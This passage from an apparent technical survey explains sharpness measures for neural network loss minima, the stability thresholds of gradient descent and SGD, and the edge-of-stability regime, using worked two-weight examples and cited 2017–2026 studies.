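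Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, discard the overall size of the curvature and keep only how unevenly it is spread. They divide the eigenvalues of one layer's Hessian by their sum, to get shares pᵢ, and define the measure as the negative of the Rényi entropy of order α:

−(1/(1 − α)) log Σᵢ pᵢ^α

Here α is a chosen parameter, not a scaling factor. With order 2, the minimum with 100 equal curvatures scores −4.61 and the minimum with one dominant curvature scores −0.02, so the second counts as sharper. Rescaling a layer multiplies all its eigenvalues by the same factor, so their shares don't change. This invariance holds only for one layer at a time. In the two-weight example, each layer has one eigenvalue, whose share is 1, so the measure is 0 everywhere.

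A more thorough approach uses the Fisher information matrix to measure distance by how much the network's predicted probabilities change. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* proves that sharpness measured this way stays the same under any smooth change of weights that preserves the function. Other approaches treat all equivalent weight settings as a single point, as *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) does, or take the lowest sharpness among them. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the Hessian always has zero curvature along symmetry directions, such as (a, −b) in the example, so some of a network's apparent flatness comes only from redundancy in its weights.

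Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, instead paired sharpness with the size of the weights. They used PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the average test error of a network with random noise added to its weights. For noise of standard deviation σ, the bound contains the average rise in training loss and a second term that grows with ‖w‖²/2σ². Because the bound includes both terms, inflating all the weights cannot hide sharpness. Under weight normalisation, doubling v divides the curvature by four but multiplies the squared length by four. The pairing does not correct for imbalance between layers, since both terms are larger for (10, 0.1) than for (1, 1). The bound still holds for the unbalanced weights, but it gives a weaker guarantee.

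| Measure on L(a, b) | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue, trace or Frobenius norm | 2 | 100.01 |
| Worst-case rise in loss, radius 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.50 |
| Average rise in loss, noise 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.50 |
| Average rise paired with ‖w‖²/2σ², noise 0.1 | 0.010 and 100 | 0.50 and 5,000 |
| Adaptive sharpness, worst-case rise, ρ = 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Relative flatness, either layer | 1 | 1 |
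| Rényi sharpness, either layer | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest sharpness among equivalent weights | 2 | 2 |

### Invariance is not prediction

Zhang, Sun and Liu call invariance necessary but not sufficient for a useful measure. A measure that gave every network the same score would be invariant, and Rényi sharpness comes close to this in the example, since it would still be 0 if the network had learned to multiply by 5 instead of 1. Fisher geometry can lose just as much information. With squared error, the Fisher matrix computed on the training inputs equals the Hessian at every exact fit. The curvature of the loss relative to that matrix is then 1 in every direction where the loss curves, whether or not the network generalizes well.

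A measure that does distinguish between functions has to score some better than others, and whether those are the right ones depends on the data. The model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, trained to return 2 for the input (1, 1), has a raw sharpness of 2 at every exact fit. Relative flatness is 4 for the weights (1, 1), 8 for (2, 0) and 39,208 for (100, −98), because for a linear model it is a multiple of the squared length of the weights. The weights with the lowest score, (1, 1), are right if the true rule is to add the inputs. But doubling the first input fits the training example equally well, and if that is the true rule, the right weights are (2, 0), which score worse than (1, 1).

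Andriushchenko and colleagues found a similar conflict between two invariant measures in networks made of many copies of L(a, b), which multiply each input xᵢ by βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. When the inputs are uncorrelated and equally scaled, one version of average-case adaptive sharpness is proportional to the sum of the |βᵢ|, and the worst-case version is proportional to the largest |βᵢ|. A network with β = (3, 0, 0) is therefore flatter than one with β = (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) by the average-case measure, but sharper by the worst-case measure. The average-case measure is a good guide when only a few inputs matter, and the worst-case measure is a good guide when all of them matter about equally. They then trained 200 such networks on a problem where 90% of the true coefficients were zero. The average-case measure ranked the networks by test loss fairly well, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 (1 would be a perfect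 match), and the two measures sometimes moved in opposite directions.

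## Which minima an optimiser can stay at

Rescaling a network's layers doesn't change its function, but it does change the sharpness of the loss and where gradient descent can stay. If the loss rises too steeply around a minimum, each step overshoots it and leaves the weights farther away than before.

### The threshold for gradient descent

Suppose a single weight is a distance x from a minimum with curvature S. The loss there is about ½Sx² above its lowest value and the slope is Sx, so one step of gradient descent changes the distance to

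x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x

Every step multiplies the distance from the minimum by the same factor, 1 − ηS. With a learning rate η of 0.1, a curvature S of 5 gives a factor of 0.5, and the weight approaches the minimum. A curvature of 15 gives −0.5, so the weight still approaches but switches sides at each step. At a curvature of 20 the factor is −1, and the weight jumps back and forth between two points. At any higher curvature, the weight moves farther away with each step. The distance stays bounded only if S is at most 2/η.

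With many weights, the same calculation applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, and the most sharply curved direction becomes unstable first. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) state in a lemma in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* that a minimum is linearly stable if and only if its sharpness is at most 2/η. "Linearly" means that the analysis replaces the loss with its quadratic approximation. Along the valley floor the curvature is zero and the factor is 1, so a displacement neither grows nor shrinks.

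In the two-weight network with loss L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)², a learning rate of 0.1 puts the sharpness threshold at 20. The sharpness at (1, 1) is 2, and near it each step reduces the distance to the curve of minima by about a fifth. At (10, 0.1) the sharpness is 100.01, and near it each step multiplies the error by about −9. From (10, 0.101), where the output is too high by 0.01, one step makes it too low by 0.09 and the next makes it too high by 0.81. Among minima where both weights are positive, gradient descent can stay only at those with a between 0.22 and 4.47. A learning rate of 0.9 narrows this range to between 0.79 and 1.26, and above 1 no minimum is stable.

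All these minima compute the same function, so here stability restricts only the balance between the two weights. Stability can also restrict the function. If the network must return y instead of 1, the exact fits satisfy ab = y, and their sharpness, a² + b², is at least 2|y|. With a learning rate of 0.1, no exact fit is stable when y is above 10.

Other optimisers have different thresholds. Momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one, raises the threshold for full-batch training to 2(1 + β)/η, or 3.8/η for the common choice β = 0.9. Methods that divide each step by an estimate of the curvature can stay at almost any minimum. Wu, Ma and E trained a network with one such method, L-BFGS, and reached a minimum with a test accuracy of 69.5%. When they switched to gradient descent or SGD, the network left that minimum for a flatter one, with a test accuracy of 70.8%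 for gradient descent and 73.3% for SGD.

The quadratic approximation must also be accurate. With cross-entropy loss, which never reaches zero, the curvature shrinks as a classifier becomes more confident. Most of the theory therefore uses squared error, for which exact fits are true minima.

### The threshold for SGD

At an exact fit, every training example's own loss is at its minimum, but the examples can differ in curvature. Consider one weight again, and let example i have curvature aᵢ. With batches of one, a step on that example multiplies the distance by 1 − ηaᵢ. Averaged over the examples, the factor is 1 − ηa, where a is the mean curvature (not the weight a of the two-weight network). This is the same as for gradient descent, but an average can stay near zero while individual runs swing ever more widely to both sides. Wu, Ma and E therefore follow the mean squared distance, which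 each step multiplies by

(1 − ηa)² + η²s²

where s is the standard deviation of the aᵢ. This comes from averaging (1 − ηaᵢ)² = 1 − 2ηaᵢ + η²aᵢ² and writing the mean of aᵢ² as a² + s². The minimum is stable in the mean-square sense if the factor is at most 1, or equivalently if

a + s²/a ≤ 2/η

The spread s, which Wu, Ma and E call non-uniformity, thus acts like extra sharpness.

The condition accounts for their example with minima at 0 and 1, where SGD with a learning rate of 0.7 stays only at 0. The loss is the average of two functions:

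f₁(x) = min{x², 0.1(x − 1)²} and f₂(x) = min{x², 1.9(x − 1)²}

The second derivatives are both 2 at 0, and they are 0.2 and 3.8 at 1. Their mean is 2 at both minima, but s is 0 at the first and 1.8 at the second. The mean-square factor is therefore 0.16 at 0 and 0.16 + 1.59 = 1.75 at 1. (The paper's text gives the curvatures at 1 as 0.1 and 1.9, half their true values, which would make both minima stable.) Gradient descent can stay at either minimum with any learning rate up to 1, but SGD can stay at the minimum at 1 only with a rate up to 0.55.

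Larger batches average out the differences in curvature between examples. For batches of B examples out of n, ps² replaces s² in the condition, where p = (n − B)/(B(n − 1)), or about 1/B in a large dataset. If half of a large dataset had curvature 0.2 and the other half 3.8, the highest stable learning rate would be 0.55 for single examples, 0.83 for batches of 4 and 0.98 for batches of 32.

Mulayoff and Michaeli (2023), in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD*, derived the exact mean-square stability threshold for any number of weights. The threshold never falls as the batch grows, and it equals that of a simpler algorithm that takes a single-example step with probability p and a full-gradient step otherwise. They tested the theory by training small networks on part of MNIST from large initial weights, which made the nearest minima unstable. With batches of one or two, the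 final sharpness was well below 2/η, but an estimate that included the spread of curvature matched 2/η over a wide range of learning rates. With batches of 32 or more, the final sharpness was almost exactly 2/η, as for gradient descent. Typical batches are at least that large, so the noise may often do little to tighten the limit on sharpness itself. *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (2023) likewise reports that the gap between the limits for SGD and gradient descent is often very small at practical batch sizes.

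When batches are small, momentum can tighten the limit on sharpness instead of loosening it. According to *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026), SGD with momentum then has about the same threshold as plain SGD with learning rate η/(1 − β), which is ten times η when β = 0.9.

Wu, Ma and E also showed that the condition can predict when SGD leaves a minimum. They trained a network on clothing pictures from Fashion-MNIST, some with random labels. Gradient descent with a learning rate η of 0.1 reached a minimum where the many-weight version of s was 51.7. SGD can be stable at a minimum only if this number is at most about √B/η, which is 20 for a batch size B of 4 and 100 for a batch size of 100. When they switched to SGD at the same learning rate, SGD left the minimum within a few steps with batches of 4 but stayed there with batches of 100.

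However, a few runs with long unlucky streaks can dominate a mean square. If half the steps multiply the distance to the minimum by 0.1 and half by 1.5, the mean square grows by 13% per step, but almost every run converges because one step of each kind multiplies the distance by only 0.15. *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) therefore uses the Lyapunov exponent, the average logarithm of the growth factor per step, and shows that typical runs converge if and only if it is negative. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a similar theorem for generic exact fits. In the example with two minima, SGD with a learning rate of 0.7 leaves the minimum at 1 by either criterion. The Lyapunov criterion is weaker and in principle allows SGD to converge far above gradient descent's threshold, but Mulayoff and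 Michaeli point out that extensive experiments have not found this.

### A limit on many curvatures at once

In *When does SGD favor flat minima?*, Wu, Zhang and Su (2022) derived a limit that does not involve s. It relies on two features of SGD noise near an exact fit with squared error. The noise shrinks with the loss, because each example's gradient is proportional to its error, and it is strongest in the steep directions. In the ideal case, the covariance of the noise from a single example is

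Σ = 2L·H

where L is the current loss and H the Hessian. Averaging over a batch divides the covariance by B. The noise in one step then adds ½(η²/B)·tr(HΣ) to the expected loss, which equals (η²/B)‖H‖²L, where ‖H‖ is the Frobenius norm. The rest of the step cannot make the loss negative, so the expected loss after the step is at least η²‖H‖²/B times the loss before it. If this multiple exceeds 1, the loss grows exponentially. Stability therefore requires

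‖H‖ ≤ √B/η

In general the right side is √(B/μ₀)/η, where μ₀ measures how closely the noise follows the ideal pattern.

Gradient descent alone allows every curvature to be as high as 2/η, so with a million weights the Frobenius norm could reach 2,000/η. The limit for SGD doesn't depend on the number of weights. When Wu, Zhang and Su enlarged a convolutional network from about 10⁴ to 10⁶ weights, the norm at the end of training rose only from 7.6 to 8.6. Their proof that the noise has the required pattern covers only simplified models, such as linear networks with unlimited data, but they also measured the pattern in standard image classifiers.

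The Frobenius limit is compatible with Mulayoff and Michaeli's finding that moderate batches barely change the maximum sharpness. A single curvature of 2/η satisfies the limit whenever B is at least 4. With batches of 32 and μ₀ = 1, a minimum can have at most eight curvatures of 2/η. On CIFAR-10, μ₀ was about 0.01, which raises that number to about 800. The limit therefore mainly excludes minima that are steep in many directions.

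The trace gives more weight to moderate curvatures. *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) shows that the trace is at most 2/η at a linearly stable minimum. This bound can hold only for small batches, because full-batch gradient descent can stay at a minimum where several curvatures are each close to 2/η, and their sum exceeds the bound.

### Stable networks with one input

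For a network with one input and one hidden layer of ReLU units, Qiao and colleagues convert the limit on sharpness into a limit on the function. Its graph consists of straight pieces joined at bends. A unit with output v·ReLU(wx − b) makes a bend where wx = b and changes the slope there by |vw|. At any stable solution,

Σ |change in slope| · g(position) ≤ 1/η − ½ + c√(2L)

where the sum runs over the bends, L is the training loss and c is the largest input size, or 1 if that is larger. The weight g is high in the middle of the data and falls towards zero at the ends.

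The inequality holds for the same reason that a² + b² is never less than 2|ab|. Rescaling a unit changes v and w but not |vw|, and |vw| sets a lower bound on the curvature. This bound is higher when the unit is active on more examples, because changing its weights then changes the outputs for all of them. Dinh and colleagues showed that rescaling can make any ReLU network sharp, but for these networks, no choice of weights gives a flat minimum if the function bends too much in the middle of the data.

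Fitting noise exactly requires a function whose slope changes a lot. Suppose the n inputs are evenly spaced and the labels are pure noise of typical size σ. Neighbouring inputs are about 1/n apart and their labels differ by about σ, so the slope between them is about σn. The fitted curve has to zigzag, changing slope by about σn at around n places, so its total change in slope is about σn². A stable solution can have a total of only about 1/η, where η is the learning rate, so gradient descent cannot converge to an exact fit unless η is of order 1/n² or smaller. Doubling the amount of data therefore means dividing the learning rate by four. The result holds for any number of hidden units.

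Qiao and colleagues also show that the gap between training and test error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/5), up to logarithmic factors, away from the ends of the data. For evenly distributed inputs, this region can be the middle two-thirds. If the training error is also no higher than that of the true function, the error in estimating that function shrinks as n^(−4/5), which is nearly the best possible rate. Gradient descent met this condition in their experiments, but they do not prove that it must. A higher learning rate gives a smoother solution, but a rate that is too high excludes the true function if that function bends a lot.

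### Many inputs and neural shattering

The image classifier that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained did fit random labels, but it had thousands of inputs. With more inputs, a unit can be active on fewer examples, and stability then limits it less. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, studied inputs spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. They proved that the gap between training and test error still shrinks as n grows, but that the guarantee weakens rapidly with d. The proof builds functions that satisfy the stability limit but are hard to learn:

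1. Choose a direction and make a ReLU unit active only within a depth ε² of the ball's surface. It then responds only to a thin cap, which holds a share of about ε^(d+1) of the data.
2. Increase the unit's weights until its output is 1 at the top of the cap. This requires a slope of 1/ε², but g is only about ε^(2d+4) there. The unit therefore adds just ε^(2d+2) to the weighted sum that stability limits.
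3. Add units in other directions, each with its own cap. The surface has room for about ε^(−(d−1)) caps that do not overlap, and together their units add only about ε^(d+3).
4. Give each unit a positive or negative sign. Every combination of signs satisfies the limit, and examples in one cap contain no information about the sign in another.
5. Use about ε^(−(d+1)) training examples, with label noise of size 1. Each cap then contains about one example, too few to determine its sign reliably. The caps fill about ε² of the ball, so the average squared error is of order ε², or n^(−2/(d+1)).

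Ignoring constants, d = 10 and ε = ½ give 512 caps, whose units use up only 0.0001 of the weighted sum. With about 2,000 examples, the error is still around ¼. At this rate, halving the worst-case gap takes about 45 times as much data in ten dimensions and about 10¹⁵ times as much in a hundred. With weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights, the guaranteed gap shrinks as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data in any dimension.

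Liang, Qiao and colleagues found that gradient descent produces such solutions and called this neural shattering. They trained a network with 2,048 hidden units on 512 noisy examples of a linear function with ten inputs. With a learning rate of 0.9, the sharpness hovered around 2/η, but each unit was active on at most about 10% of the examples and had large weights. The network's mean squared error against the true function was 1.105 on the training inputs, about the same as the variance of the noise, so it had memorised the noise. Training with weight decay and a learning rate of 0.01 reduced the error to 0.055. The two runs differed in both settings, but the second was much more accurate even though its learning rate limited sharpness far less.

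The effect depends on the shape of the data as well as the number of input variables. On the surface of a sphere, a plane can separate any single point from all the others, so a network can use one unit per training example. Each unit then affects only one of the n terms in the average loss, which keeps the loss's curvature small. In *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025) proved that such a network can fit any labels of size up to D with a sharpness of at most 1 + (D² + 2)/n. For large n, a sharpness close to 1 is therefore enough to fit noise on the sphere, whereas fitting noise with a single, evenly spaced input variable requires a sharpness of order n².

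If the data lie on a few flat pieces of dimension m, the guarantee depends on m instead of d. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues compared two sets of inputs in 50 dimensions. A network trained on points from a sphere memorised the noise and ended with an error of 1.02, while one trained on points from 20 lines ended with an error of 0.07. When the inputs were handwritten digits from MNIST, gradient descent resisted overfitting for tens of thousands of steps, but it quickly fitted the same number of random Gaussian inputs. Stability may therefore limit overfitting more on natural images than the results for a ball suggest, though the theorems cover only networks with one hidden layer.

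### Choosing among stable minima

Even where stability excludes bad solutions, it usually leaves many others. Wu, Ma and E trained networks on 1,000 examples with full-batch gradient descent and measured the sharpness at the end:

| Learning rate | Threshold 2/η | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 53.5 | 198.9 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 39.3 | 39.8 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
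| 0.5 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 | diverged |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | diverged |

No run ended above its threshold, but most ended just below it. Runs with higher learning rates reached flatter minima, which would also have been stable at the lower rates. Wu, Ma and E suggest that sharp minima may be far more numerous than flat ones. In the Fashion-MNIST run with the lowest learning rate, however, the sharpness was only about a quarter of the threshold. The stability condition does not explain why most runs ended near the threshold or why this one ended well below it.

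The stability condition also doesn't determine what happens after the weights leave an unstable minimum. They may diverge or move to a flatter part of the landscape, and real networks can train for long periods with sharpness slightly above 2/η without diverging. Noise can also move the weights among stable exact fits, along the zero-loss set, before they settle.

In the two-weight network, the starting point determines which minimum gradient descent reaches. With a learning rate of 0.1, a run from (0.5, 0.5) still ends at (1, 1), but a run from (4, 0) ends near (3.98, 0.25), where the sharpness is about 16. Both minima are stable, and gradient descent does not move from the second to the first.

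## The edge of stability

The stability threshold limits where gradient descent can settle, but it doesn't explain why so many runs finish just below it. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and four co-authors reported in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that the threshold matters long before training ends. They trained networks on the full training set with a fixed learning rate η and tracked the sharpness. It rose as the loss fell, which they called progressive sharpening, until it reached 2/η and hovered there. From then on, the loss went up and down over short periods but kept falling over long ones. They named this regime the edge of stability and found it with many architectures, datasets and loss functions.

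Classical analysis of gradient descent guarantees a falling loss only while the sharpness stays below 2/η. It does not account for networks at the edge of stability, which repeatedly cross this threshold without diverging.

### One training run

In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) trained a vision transformer to classify images from part of CIFAR-10. They used squared error and a learning rate of 0.01, which puts the threshold at 200.

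The sharpness reached 200 at about step 2,900. The weights then began to jump back and forth along the top eigenvector of the Hessian, the direction of greatest curvature, as the quadratic approximation predicts. At a sharpness of 210, for example, each step multiplies the displacement by −1.1, which makes it grow tenfold in 24 steps. The growing oscillation soon made the loss rise. Then the sharpness dropped quickly below 200, the oscillation died down and the loss resumed its fall. The sharpness slowly rose again, and the cycle repeated.

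Around step 3,600, a second eigenvalue reached 200 and the weights began to oscillate in two directions at once, and later in three. Steps become erratic and often chaotic when the weights oscillate in several directions, but in this run all the eigenvalues at the edge stayed close to 200.

### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

A quadratic approximation can't account for the drop, because its curvature is the same everywhere. Damian, Nichani and Lee showed in 2023 that the next term in the expansion of the loss is enough. Suppose the weights oscillate around a centre w̄ and are currently a distance x from it along the top eigenvector u. The gradient there is approximately

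∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w̄)

where S is the sharpness and ∇S is the direction in which it rises fastest. The first term is the ordinary gradient at the centre. The second drives the oscillation, and it cancels over successive steps because x keeps changing sign. The third does not cancel, because x² is positive on both sides. Averaged over the oscillation, the gradient is therefore

∇L + ½σ²∇S

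where σ² is the average of x². Gradient descent subtracts this, so it moves towards lower sharpness as well as lower loss. The reason is that weights displaced by x have an extra loss of about ½Sx², and one way to reduce that extra loss is to move to where S is smaller. This mechanism is called self-stabilisation.

The downward push on sharpness grows with the square of the oscillation's size, so an oscillation ten times as large lowers the sharpness a hundred times as fast. This is why the sharpness climbs slowly and drops abruptly.

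This effect can be derived exactly for the two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)². One step of gradient descent multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²r², where r = ab − 1 is the error. For very small steps this factor is practically 1, but a large oscillating error shrinks the imbalance between the weights. At an exact fit the sharpness is √((a² − b²)² + 4), so it falls as the imbalance shrinks.

Gradient descent can leave an unstable minimum without diverging. With a learning rate of 0.1, the sharpness threshold for stability is 20. A run from (5, 0.21) starts close to a minimum with a sharpness of 25. The error changes sign at every step and at first grows by half each time. Within 12 steps, the loss climbs from 0.001 to 8.4. By then the imbalance between the two parameters has shrunk enough for the oscillation to fade, and the run settles near (3.57, 0.28), where the sharpness is 12.8, below the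 threshold.

This run has only one cycle because every point on the curve of exact fits has zero loss, so nothing pushes the sharpness back up. The vision transformer was still descending when it reached the edge of stability, and further descent kept raising its sharpness.

### The central flow

The individual steps at the edge are hard to analyse, but their average is simpler. Cohen and colleagues model it with a differential equation, the central flow, in which one unit of time is one training step. With one eigenvalue at the edge, it is

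dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

To find σ², they take from experiments that the sharpness stays at 2/η. Descending the loss pushes it up and the oscillation pushes it down, and only one value of σ² makes the two cancel:

σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖²

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when moving downhill raises the sharpness. When the inner product is negative, or the sharpness is below the threshold, σ² is zero and the equation reduces to gradient flow, the path gradient descent would follow with infinitely small steps.

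An example from Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, has only two variables. The loss is

½(y + x)x² − ε(x + y)

with a small positive ε. The valley floor is near x = 0, and the curvature across it is y. The second term makes the floor slope gently downwards as y increases, so descending the valley also sharpens it. Each step of gradient descent changes y by

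η(ε − ½x²)

While x is small, y rises by ηε per step. When the oscillation in x exceeds √(2ε), or 0.14 for ε = 0.01, y falls. The rises and falls balance when x² averages 2ε. With a learning rate of 0.3, y climbs to the threshold of 6.67, fluctuates around it and then settles there.

Substituting σ² into the central flow removes the part of the gradient that would raise the sharpness. The smoothed path follows gradient flow until it reaches the boundary of the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η, and then moves along that boundary. The learning rate therefore determines both how fast the path is traveled and how much of weight space the path can reach.

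This changes the second premise of the flat-minima account, that the optimiser selects among minima by their stability. Gradient descent can avoid a sharp minimum without first reaching it, because the stability boundary can deflect its path while the loss is still high. Training then never comes near the minimum that smaller steps would have reached.

When several Hessian eigenvalues are at the edge, a matrix Σ replaces σ². It describes how strongly the weights oscillate in each direction and how those oscillations are correlated. Three conditions determine Σ: no Hessian eigenvalue may rise above 2/η, the weights may oscillate only along eigenvectors whose eigenvalues have reached 2/η, and Σ must be a valid covariance matrix.

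In the vision transformer run, gradient descent stayed close to the central flow in weight space but moved far from gradient flow. The central flow also predicted the average squared size of the oscillation along each of the three unstable directions, though the oscillations looked erratic. The loss along the central flow always falls, but more slowly than under gradient flow from the same point. The measured loss is higher because the oscillation keeps the weights up on the valley walls, and the theory predicts that the average difference is the trace of Σ divided by η. Cohen and colleagues obtained similarly close predictions for several other architectures.

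The approximation gets worse at very high learning rates. Large spikes in the loss can make it inaccurate, and on some problems small errors in Σ add up over a long training run. Both were more common with cross-entropy than with squared error. The equations also cover only full-batch training. With small batches, a curvature measured on the batches replaces ordinary sharpness at the threshold.

### New derivations in 2026

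The derivation of the central flow is informal. It averages over the oscillation without defining the average precisely, and it assumes rather than derives that the sharpness stops at 2/η. Four papers from 2026 replace different parts of the derivation.

Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Rod Flow*, begin with two successive weight settings and treat them as the ends of a rod. If c is the midpoint and δ is half the difference, the midpoint moves in one step by exactly

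−(η/2)[∇L(c + δ) + ∇L(c − δ)]

At the edge, δ reverses sign at every step, so no smooth curve can follow it, but δδᵀ is unaffected by the sign and can change smoothly. Approximating the equations for c and δδᵀ by differential equations gives Rod Flow. On a quadratic loss, it predicts that the rod shrinks if the sharpness is below 2/η and grows if it is above, so the threshold follows from the equations and does not have to be assumed. Expanding the gradients around the midpoint recovers the central flow's equation for the centre. In tests, Rod Flow was more accurate than the central flow on a convolutional network and somewhat less accurate on a transformer and a simple layered network. Regis and Chewi started all the comparisons after the turbulent first cycles.

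If a loss's curvature decreases away from its centre, gradient descent can oscillate indefinitely with the sharpness at the centre a little above the threshold of 2/η. Take the loss ½·21w² − ¼w⁴ and a learning rate of 0.1. The sharpness at w = 0 is 21, and the threshold is 20. At w = 1 the slope is 20, so one step leads to w = −1, and the next leads back. The curvature averaged along each step is exactly 20, equal to the threshold.

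Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, gives the size of the oscillation an equation of its own. The centre moves with the average of the gradients at the two ends, as in Rod Flow, while the direction turns towards the top eigenvector and the size x follows

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x

with time now scaled so that one training step lasts η. The oscillation needs time to grow after the sharpness crosses the threshold, so the sharpness overshoots, falls back and rings before it settles. The central flow adjusts the oscillation instantly and so misses this first stage. Edge Flow reproduced it in networks of four architectures on small subsets of CIFAR-10, though the timing of the oscillations did not match exactly. It is also cheaper to compute than the central flow. At its coarsest setting, simulating a run costs about three times as much as the run itself.

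Berthier argues that the central flow becomes exact in the limit where a valley's walls are very steep compared with the slope of its floor. When ε, the ratio of the floor's slope to the walls' steepness, is small, the motion has three separate timescales. The weights jump across the valley at every step, the sharpness cycles over about 1/√ε steps, and the weights travel along the valley over about 1/ε steps. For ε = 0.0001, these are 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. As ε shrinks, the fluctuations shrink in proportion to √ε, and the path approaches the central flow. The calculation matches terms order by order and doesn't bound the error, so Berthier presents the results as well-supported conjectures, not theorems. The results also assume that the limiting path stays within the stable region, which fails in some artificial examples.

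These three papers describe what happens at the edge. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, tries to explain why training gets there at all. If step k moves the weights by dₖ, and rₖ is a weighted average of the curvature along that step, the loss changes by exactly

−½‖dₖ‖²(2/η − rₖ)

Adding up the first K steps gives

Σ ‖dₖ‖²(2/η − rₖ) = 2(L₀ − L_K)

where L₀ and L_K are the losses at the start and the end. The right side has an upper limit, because the loss can fall only so far. If the total of the squared step lengths keeps growing, the average curvature, weighted by those squared lengths, must therefore approach 2/η. In Litman's runs at four learning rates, it did.

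But for the loss ½w² and a learning rate of 0.1, the curvature stays at 1, far below the threshold of 20. The identity still holds, because the steps shrink so quickly that their squared lengths add up to only about a tenth of the starting loss. The argument shows that a run must reach high curvature if it keeps taking substantial steps without reducing the loss much. It doesn't explain why neural network loss landscapes produce such runs.

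### Why sharpness rises in the first place

Progressive sharpening has no general explanation. Cohen and colleagues call it theoretically unexplained and take it as given, and Regis and Chewi still listed it as an open problem in February 2026. Researchers have derived it in simplified models, such as quadratic regression. It is also easy to build into an example like Berthier's, where the valley narrows as it descends, but it is less clear why the valleys of real networks narrow.

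In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with batches of 4,096 images, using ten optimisers and learning rates from 10⁻⁷ up to the point where training broke down. All runs of a given network started from the same weights and lasted 200,000 steps. Because momentum effectively multiplies the learning rate, they compared runs by effective learning rate.

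Below the edge, each network's sharpness fell and then rose along almost the same curve whichever optimiser was used, and its loss also followed a common curve. The shapes of these curves depended on the architecture. At the edge, the optimiser and the learning rate determined the sharpness, and the architecture no longer mattered. For example, two forms of momentum with the same setting gave almost identical results until they reached the edge, where their sharpness settled at different levels.

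Progressive sharpening therefore seems to come from the network, the data and the starting point, while the optimiser limits how far the sharpness can rise. At a high enough learning rate, the threshold is lower than the initial sharpness, and the sharpness falls during training. At a low rate, training may end before the sharpness reaches the threshold. That would explain why Wu, Ma and E's Fashion-MNIST run with the lowest learning rate ended so far below its threshold.

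### Measuring sharpness in language models

Most of these experiments used small image classifiers. Language models differ in size, optimiser and learning rate, which usually rises during warm-up and later decays.

Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. With these divisors on the diagonal of a matrix P, stability depends on the largest eigenvalue of

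P^(−½) H P^(−½)

which is the preconditioned sharpness. It can move in the opposite direction to ordinary sharpness. If the curvature halves while the divisors fall to a quarter, the preconditioned sharpness doubles.

Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, derive the threshold for Adam with weight decay:

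(2/η − γ) · (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

Here γ is the weight decay strength, and β₁ controls how much weight Adam's running average gives to past gradients. With the common value β₁ = 0.9, the second factor is 19. For a learning rate of 0.0003 and γ = 0.1, the threshold is about 127,000, and weight decay lowers it by only about 2.

Computing the top eigenvalue of a large model's Hessian can take hundreds of iterations, and the fast attention code in modern training programs often can't compute second derivatives. Kalra and colleagues therefore measure the critical sharpness instead, defined as 2/η_c, where η_c is the smallest learning rate at which the optimiser's next update would raise the loss. To find η_c, they double or halve a trial rate until they have one value that lowers the loss and one that raises it, then repeatedly halve the interval between them. This usually takes five or six evaluations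 of the loss.

For plain gradient descent, a step along the gradient g changes the loss by about −η‖g‖² + ½η²gᵀHg. This becomes positive when η exceeds 2‖g‖²/gᵀHg, so the critical sharpness is approximately

gᵀHg / ‖g‖²

The critical sharpness is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by the share of the squared gradient along each eigenvector. It can be far below the sharpness. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in all others, and only 1% of the squared gradient lies in the steep direction, the critical sharpness is about 2. In a full-batch test on CIFAR-10, the critical sharpness stayed nearly constant early in training while the sharpness was already rising, and then jumped to 2/η. At the edge of stability, the critical sharpness is closer to the sharpness because the oscillation aligns the gradient with the steepest direction.

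In small GPT-style models, Kalra and colleagues measured both critical and preconditioned sharpness. The preconditioned sharpness fell as the learning rate rose during warm-up, stayed at the threshold while the rate was constant, and rose again when the rate decayed. The critical sharpness followed the same pattern at a somewhat lower level.

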